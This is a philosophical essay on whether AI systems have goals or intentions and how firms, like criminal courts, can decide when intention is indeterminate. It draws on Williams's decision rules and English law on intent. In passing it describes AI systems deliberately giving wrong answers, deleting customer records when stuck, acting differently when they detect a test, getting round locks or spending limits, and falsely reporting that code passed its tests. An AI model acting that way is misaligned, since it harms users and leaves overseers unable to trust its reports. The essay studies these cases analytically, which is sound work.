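The result also depends on how the system works. Shanahan and colleagues note that a model could write the object down in a hidden record. Some newer systems keep the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and a model that has written "teapot" there has a definite secret. Most objectives that people attribute to AI systems don't depend on such secrets. If a user asks for a working website, the request stays in the conversation, where the model can refer to it at every step.

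### Weights, personas and conversations

We have to say what "the AI" refers to before we ask whether it has an objective. The same weights can run thousands of conversations at once and play a different character in each. "The AI" could mean the weights, one of the characters (often called a *persona*) or a single conversation.

| What we judge | What the attribution claims | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
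| The weights | The model tends towards the outcome whatever part it plays | Vary the prompts and the personas |
| A persona | The character tends towards the outcome whenever the model plays it | Keep the persona and vary the conversations |
| A single conversation | This run works towards the outcome | Rerun the conversation from different points |

The loan model's critical language is a feature of its weights, because training built it in for every application. The secret agent who lies to the President is a persona, and the question about the teapot concerns a single conversation.

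Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the *simulator*, which is the model together with the program that runs it, from the characters it simulates. They hold that the simulator has no goals, "not even simulated versions", though a character can behave as if it had some. On this view, someone who gets a chatbot to make threats has produced a threatening character and hasn't uncovered what the model really wants. They were writing about models that had not yet had the further training companies use to make them helpful and polite. That training gives most chatbots a default persona that turns up in nearly every conversation, so it is more reasonable to ask what that persona tends to pursue. Shanahan and colleagues also concede that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" if the character can send emails.

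Apparent disagreements about AI systems sometimes disappear once we specify the unit. It may be true that the secret agent wants to deceive the President and false that Gemini wants to deceive anybody. But some cases stay unclear. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, a user asks Gemma, a Google model, a question about viruses, says a correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and insists on a one-letter reply. Gemma gives a wrong letter, then explains that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Even if we consider only that conversation, it is hard to say whether Gemma was trying to deceive the user, since it revealed the trick at once.

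### Whether language models have intentions

Philosophers also disagree about whether language models have intentions at all. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, think there is some evidence that they do, if we accept interpretivism. On this view, which is like Dennett's, a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation has to be accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and be easy to use. For example, "The apple wants to reach the ground" is easy to use but is a poor explanation, because we can't use it to predict when apples will fall.

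Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what else is probably true of Lu. It may answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain these answers from the model's training data and weights, but nobody could use such an explanation to predict its next answer. Anyone can predict much of what the model will say by assuming it believes that Lu is a historian of France. Lederman and Mahowald accept that some of a model's behaviour won't fit the beliefs we attribute to it, just as shivering and slips of the tongue don't fit people's intentions. But if a model kept contradicting itself about everything, they would say it had no beliefs.

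Their other argument is that models can introduce new names. In their example, a model writes a story about Robespierre under the invented name "Marion Starlight". On a standard theory, a new name refers to someone only if whoever introduces it intends it to. So either the model had such an intention, or we need a different theory of names, or the name doesn't refer to anyone.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept the link between meaning and intention but draw the opposite conclusion from it. If Ada says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that a language model can't have such an intention, because its training teaches it only how likely one piece of text is to follow another. If it intends anything, it intends to predict the next piece.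 So when a model writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, there is no fact about what it means by "bat". Readers supply the meaning, as they would if an ant happened to trace those words.

One reason given for thinking that a model can't mean a particular kind of bat by "bat" is that it encodes the word as the same list of numbers whichever kind the text is about. This is true only before the first layer. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that each layer of the model then updates the list using the words that come before "bat". By the later layers, "bat" in a text about caves can have a different encoding from "bat" in a text about cricket. This doesn't prove that the model means one kind or the other, but it removes that reason for thinking it can't.

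The claim that a model could only intend to predict text is also doubtful. Smith and colleagues compare it to saying that every animal's goal is to spread its genes. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but a hungry fox is trying to catch a rabbit. Training might likewise have selected models for predicting text but produced systems that pursue other things, either as a means of predicting text or as a result of later training.

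Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the meaning of the model's words is indeterminate, but they deny outright that the model intends to communicate. Someone who agreed with them would have no reason to treat the question of intention as indeterminate.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models act in a stable and organised enough way to have beliefs, desires and intentions. They are impressed by coding agents, which break a task into steps, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. These are several of the roles by which Bratman characterised intention. An agent usually gets its goal from a user and starts the next session with no memory of the last, but these don't seem to be strong objections to its having intentions. Ada can intend to write a report because her manager asked for one, and forget about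 it as soon as it is finished.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the view that a model has goals. A slight change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to explain if it has a settled goal. One reply they consider is that each session is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. But in Luo and colleagues' experiments, models changed their secret choices within a conversation, so even a single session may be too long to count as one agent, at least where commitments aren't written down. The other reply is that a model always has the same underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. This reply could explain away almost any inconsistency, so we should accept it only if the supposed goal also helps to predict what the model will do next.

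Goldstein and Levinstein also mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that language models are so different from people that there is no determinate fact about how our existing concepts apply to them. These philosophers disagree mostly about what intentions are, so their disagreement isn't evidence for this possibility. A system that met some reasonable standards for intending and failed others would be better evidence. Suppose a coding agent works on a bug for hours, testing one repair after another, but would have given up at the first failure if the user had written "could you fix this" instead of "please fix this". Its behaviour during the run is clearly directed at fixing the bug, but there may be no definite answer to whether it is *set on* fixing the bug, as a person with that intention would be.

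## Decisions when there may be no fact

Ada's manager has to decide this month whether to train a deputy, even if there is no fact about whether Ada intends to leave. A firm that runs a coding agent has to decide what to let it do, even if there is no fact about what its goal is. Both could treat this as uncertainty and reason with probabilities. That works well when there is a fact they don't know, but it may not work when there isn't one.

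### A precaution that costs 10

Suppose a firm can take a precaution against an AI system at a cost of 10. Omitting the precaution costs 100 if the system is pursuing a harmful goal and nothing if it isn't. When the probability that the system has the goal is 20%, omitting the precaution costs 20 on average, so the firm should pay the 10. It should pay whenever the probability is above 10%.

The firm should also be willing to pay for more evidence. With a perfect test, it would buy the precaution only if the system turned out to have the goal. That would happen 20% of the time, for an average cost of 2, so the test is worth up to 8.

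Now suppose that the engineers know everything relevant about the system, but it is still indeterminate whether it has the goal. On some acceptable sharpenings of "pursues", the system has the goal and the firm should pay 10 to avoid losing 100, while on others it lacks the goal and the firm should pay nothing. A test would not help, because there is nothing left to find out. Even if exactly 20% of the sharpenings count the system as having the goal, it isn't obvious that this figure is a probability.

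This is a puzzle only if the loss of 100 depends on the goal itself and not just on what the system does. For example, the firm may have promised a customer never to run a system with that goal, and 100 is how bad breaking the promise would be.

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) gives a similar case about a person. You may have promised at a party to vote for Mary, but you now prefer Fred's policies. If you can't remember what you said, you can ask someone who was there. But asking would be pointless if you remember every word, and your words were ambiguous and you were on the borderline of being too drunk to promise anything.

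### What to believe

What you should believe about a borderline case depends partly on which theory of vagueness you accept. Epistemicists think you just don't know where the boundary lies, so you can be 20% confident that the system has the goal and calculate as before. Williams doubts that this works for moral words. Epistemicists explain the ignorance by saying that a word's meaning shifts with small changes in how people use it, but "permissible" seems to keep its meaning even between communities that apply it very differently. This objection is weaker for "pursues".

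Some philosophers hold that borderline statements are neither true nor false. On Williams's account, they should have no confidence that the system has the goal and none that it lacks it. Others hold that such statements are both true and false, and on his account they should be fully confident of both. Williams thinks the best version of either view would permit every option whose permissibility is indeterminate. He objects that this can permit too much. Suppose you have promised to bring a bower bird something blue, and you can bring either a blue spoon or a fork on the border between blue and green. You should surely bring the spoon, but it is unclear how either view can explain why.

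Degree theorists match their confidence in a claim to its degree of truth, and can say that you should choose whichever option is permissible to the highest degree. This rule gives the right answer about the spoon, but it ignores how much is at stake. If "the system has the goal" is true to degree 0.2, omitting the precaution is permissible to degree 0.8, so the firm should omit it. But if we multiply the loss by 0.2, omitting the precaution counts as a loss of 20, and the firm should pay for the precaution. Degree theorists therefore need a reason to prefer one of these calculations.

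### What to do

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2014) develops another approach, on which you have a separate set of beliefs for each sharpening and don't average them. In its example, a selfish man called Alpha is about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega will be Alpha. A broker offers to give Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha pays $100 now. This is an excellent investment if Omega is Alpha, but otherwise Alpha would prefer to spend the money on a party.

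The table applies the rules that Williams considers to the firm, supposing that 20% of the sharpenings count the system as having the goal.

| Rule | Advice to the firm | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat the case as a yes | Pay | It turns a borderline case into a definite one |
| Always treat the case as a no | Don't pay | The same |
| Weigh the loss by the share of sharpenings | Pay, because 20 is more than 10 | It seems to require degrees of truth |
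| *Caprice*: do anything that is best on some sharpening | Either | It gives very little guidance |
| Isaac Levi's rule: choose whichever of those options has the best worst case | Pay, because losing 10 is better than losing 100 | It gives the same advice if only one sharpening in a million favours paying |
| *Randomize*: choose at random, in proportion to the sharpenings | Pay with a 20% chance | It treats identical systems differently |

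Williams favours Randomize. He argues that Alpha treats Omega as himself if he always accepts the broker's offer, however small the prize, and as someone else if he always refuses. A threshold rule, under which Alpha accepts if the prize is large enough, avoids this. But Williams thinks the best rationale for that rule involves degrees of truth, and he prefers to keep the principle that every statement is either true or false. Someone who accepts degrees of truth has less reason to choose at random.

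Randomize can also lead to losses over a series of choices. Suppose the firm pays 10 for the precaution, and the supplier then offers to cancel it and refund 5. If the firm accepts, it has lost 5 and has no protection, which is worse on every sharpening than never having paid. Two independent random choices would lead to this outcome 16% of the time. Williams therefore adds that when you act, you should set aside the sharpenings on which your action was wrong. A firm that has paid will then refuse the refund.

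The philosopher Adam Elga found a harder problem. Suppose someone offers the firm 1 to wait five minutes before deciding, and the firm knows there is a 20% chance that it will pay for the precaution after waiting. On the sharpenings where the system has the goal, paying now costs 10, while waiting costs an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 − 1 = 81. On the others, doing nothing now costs 0, while waiting costs an average of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. So waiting is a mistake on every sharpening, even though the firm would gain 1 by waiting and then doing what it would have done anyway.

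Williams has two main replies. One is to judge complete plans instead of single choices, since the best plan on each sharpening begins with waiting. The other is that people make up their minds about the indeterminate question in acting, and that on each sharpening they can assume they will later act as that sharpening recommends. He is attracted to the second reply but admits that the resulting belief is arbitrary. The firm would come to believe that its system has a harmful goal because the firm happened to buy a precaution, and that belief could mislead anyone who later relied on it.

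His approach also rules out compromise. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs 3 and reduces the possible loss from 100 to 20. If there were a real 20% probability that the system had the goal, this precaution would be the best choice, with an average cost of 7. But if the system has the goal, the cheap precaution costs 23 including the loss, while the full one costs only 10. If it doesn't, the firm does better with no precaution. The cheap precaution is therefore not the best choice on any sharpening, so the firm may not choose it. Williams accepts a similar result about a patient on the borderline between life and death. The hospital may provide an excellent, expensive treatment or none at all, but not a mediocre, cheap one. This is a strong objection to his approach for the many people who would find the cheap treatment a reasonable choice.

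Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for when to choose an option whose permissibility is indeterminate. Bales (2017) offers a counterexample to two existing accounts and proposes two alternatives.

### How a criminal court decides

A jury can't return a verdict of "indeterminate", so criminal law has had to find ways of deciding cases where there may be no fact about what the defendant intended. One is to define intention more precisely.

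Duff explains in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* that English criminal law doesn't punish people for intentions they have done nothing to carry out. But the further intention with which someone acts can turn an innocent act into an offence. A man with a stone in his pocket is carrying an offensive weapon only if he intends to injure someone with it, and he is then guilty even if he never does.

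What people do intentionally also depends on what they know. In another of Duff's examples, someone drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. That person drinks the wine intentionally, but doesn't drink poison intentionally.

The simplest way to intend a result is to have it as one's purpose. In a worked example from Oxford University Press's *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, Peter acts for the purpose of killing Olive, so he intends to kill her even though he thinks his plan probably won't work.

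Cases are harder when the defendant foresaw a result but didn't aim at it. In 1974, the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burnt down a rival's house and killed the rival's children. The vote was three to two, and the three judges in the majority applied different tests. One held that it was enough that she knew death or serious injury was highly probable, another that she knew it was probable, and the third that she realised there was a serious risk of it. These tests are much like competing sharpenings of "intends".

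In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords chose a stricter test. Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the baby died of a fractured skull. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure his son. The trial judge told the jury that they could find an intention to cause serious injury if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it. The House of Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced Woollin's murder conviction with one for manslaughter. If the defendant's purpose was not to kill or seriously injure, the jury may find that he intended to only if they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty as a result of what he did, and that he realised this.

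The Woollin test differs from Bratman's account of intention. Bratman's marathon runner foresees that she will wear down her sneakers but doesn't intend to. If the test applied to her case, a court could find that she did. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, said that "intent" need not have exactly the same meaning throughout the criminal law.

The court accepted that the test would let some dangerous people escape a murder conviction. A terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. But he could still be guilty of manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence. A lesser offence therefore allows the court some compromise of the kind that Williams's rule forbids.

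### Unproved or absent?

Even a strict test has borderline cases. Suppose a man lost his temper, and the thought that he would seriously injure someone began to form but never became quite clear. The jurors might know exactly what went through his mind and still be unable to say whether he realised that injury was virtually certain.

English law deals with this through the burden of proof. The official guidance for judges, as Bond Solon, a legal training firm, quotes it, is that "the prosecution must make the jury sure that D is guilty", where D is the defendant. Jurors who think that nothing settles whether the man had the necessary intention can't be sure that he had it, so they should acquit him of murder. (What jurors understand by "sure" is another matter. McKeown, Keane and Stares report a survey suggesting that some may take it to mean "absolutely certain".)

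The court therefore treats a borderline intention as unproved rather than absent, since the jurors can't be sure that the defendant lacked it either. This distinction would matter if the burden of proof were reversed. Suppose a regulator licensed an AI system only if its developer could show that it had no harmful goal. A system with a borderline goal would be refused a licence, just as the borderline defendant is acquitted, because nobody can prove what the rule requires.

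The wording of a rule can also matter. Williams points out that "if he intended it" and "if it is true that he intended it" are equivalent in ordinary logic, but not if borderline statements are neither true nor false. On that view, a borderline defendant definitely goes free under a rule that punishes a man only if it is *true* that he intended the harm, while a rule that punishes him if he intended it leaves open whether he should be punished.

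If jurors must be sure that the man intended the harm, most theories of vagueness lead to the same result. Epistemicists hold that nobody knows which side of the boundary he is on, and degree theorists hold that jurors should be only partly confident. The exception is the theory that borderline statements are both true and false, which would allow jurors to be sure that he intended the harm and also sure that he didn't.

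A fixed burden of proof seems better for juries than Randomize. Two defendants with the same borderline state of mind should get the same verdict, and a fixed burden doesn't require anyone to count sharpenings. Williams thinks his idea of making up one's mind suits indeterminacy in the law. This is plausible for appeal court judges, who may have to choose between acceptable tests and whose choice binds later courts, but less so for a jury deciding whether one man is a murderer.

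The firm could also adopt a default, such as taking the precaution unless it can show that the system lacks the goal. The default should depend on the purpose of the rule. Criminal courts favour the defendant because a wrongful conviction is so serious, but a firm has no similar reason to favour its software.

### Asking what it would do

The firm may be able to avoid the question of whether the system has the goal. So far, the cost of 100 has depended on the goal itself. More often, the cost comes from something the system might do, such as deleting a customer's records. The firm can then ask how likely the system is to do this under particular conditions.

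Suppose that in tests the system deletes records in 2% of ordinary tasks, but in 25% of tasks that it can't otherwise complete. If each deletion costs 100 and the precaution costs 10 per task, the average loss without the precaution is 2 for ordinary tasks and 25 for the others. The firm should pay for the precaution only when a task is likely to get stuck. Two engineers can agree on these figures and on what to do, even if one thinks the system wants to finish its tasks whatever the harm and the other thinks it only has a bad habit.

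This approach works whenever a decision depends only on future behaviour, as decisions about access, insurance and staffing often do. Ada's manager needs to know how likely she is to leave by the summer, how much notice she would give, and whether a four-day week would keep her. He may be uncertain about all three, but he can assign probabilities to the possible answers, and he doesn't need to know whether she intends to leave.

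But replacing the attribution altogether would make prediction harder. The test results cover only the conditions the firm tried, and the system may behave differently if it detects a test. An attribution can suggest what to test next. If the first engineer is right, the system should also get round a locked file or a spending limit when it is stuck, while a mere habit of deleting records probably wouldn't lead it to do so. So the firm can use "it wants to finish at any cost" as a hypothesis without assuming that it is definitely true or false.

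Asking what an agent would do, instead of what it intends, is least satisfactory when we are assigning blame. Consider a hot-tempered man who has picked up a stone because he likes its colour. He might well throw it at anyone who insulted him, but he isn't carrying it to hurt anyone. If we asked only what he would do, we might treat him like a man who has armed himself for a fight.

English law once tried to do without the defendant's actual state of mind. In 1960, the House of Lords heard the case of a driver who had killed a policeman by driving off while the policeman clung to the car. It ruled that the law should treat the driver as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have. The ruling drew severe criticism, and Parliament reversed its effect in 1967. The House of Lords later said that murder depends on "what was in the mind of the man accused". When a machine causes harm,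 blame usually falls on the people who built or ran it, so it is their knowledge and purposes that matter.

Even if nothing settles whether an AI system meant to mislead, a firm can ask other questions that help it decide which of the system's reports to rely on. If the system reports that its code passed every test when it didn't, the firm can ask whether it would have said the same if it had expected someone to check, and whether its errors usually make its work look better. When a person says something false, we usually also want to know whether they lied, because a friend who lied to you has wronged you in a way that a friend who made a mistake has not, even if you should be equally careful about believing either of them in future.

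Something similar is true of trust. We can rely on an alarm clock because we know what it will do, and for many uses of AI such reliance is enough. But if Ada tells her friend "I'll stay until you've found someone to replace me", she is giving her word rather than forecasting her own behaviour, and the friend can hold her to it. If the friend then works out that there is a 70% chance she will stay, the estimate may be accurate and useful, but the friend is no longer taking Ada's word for it.
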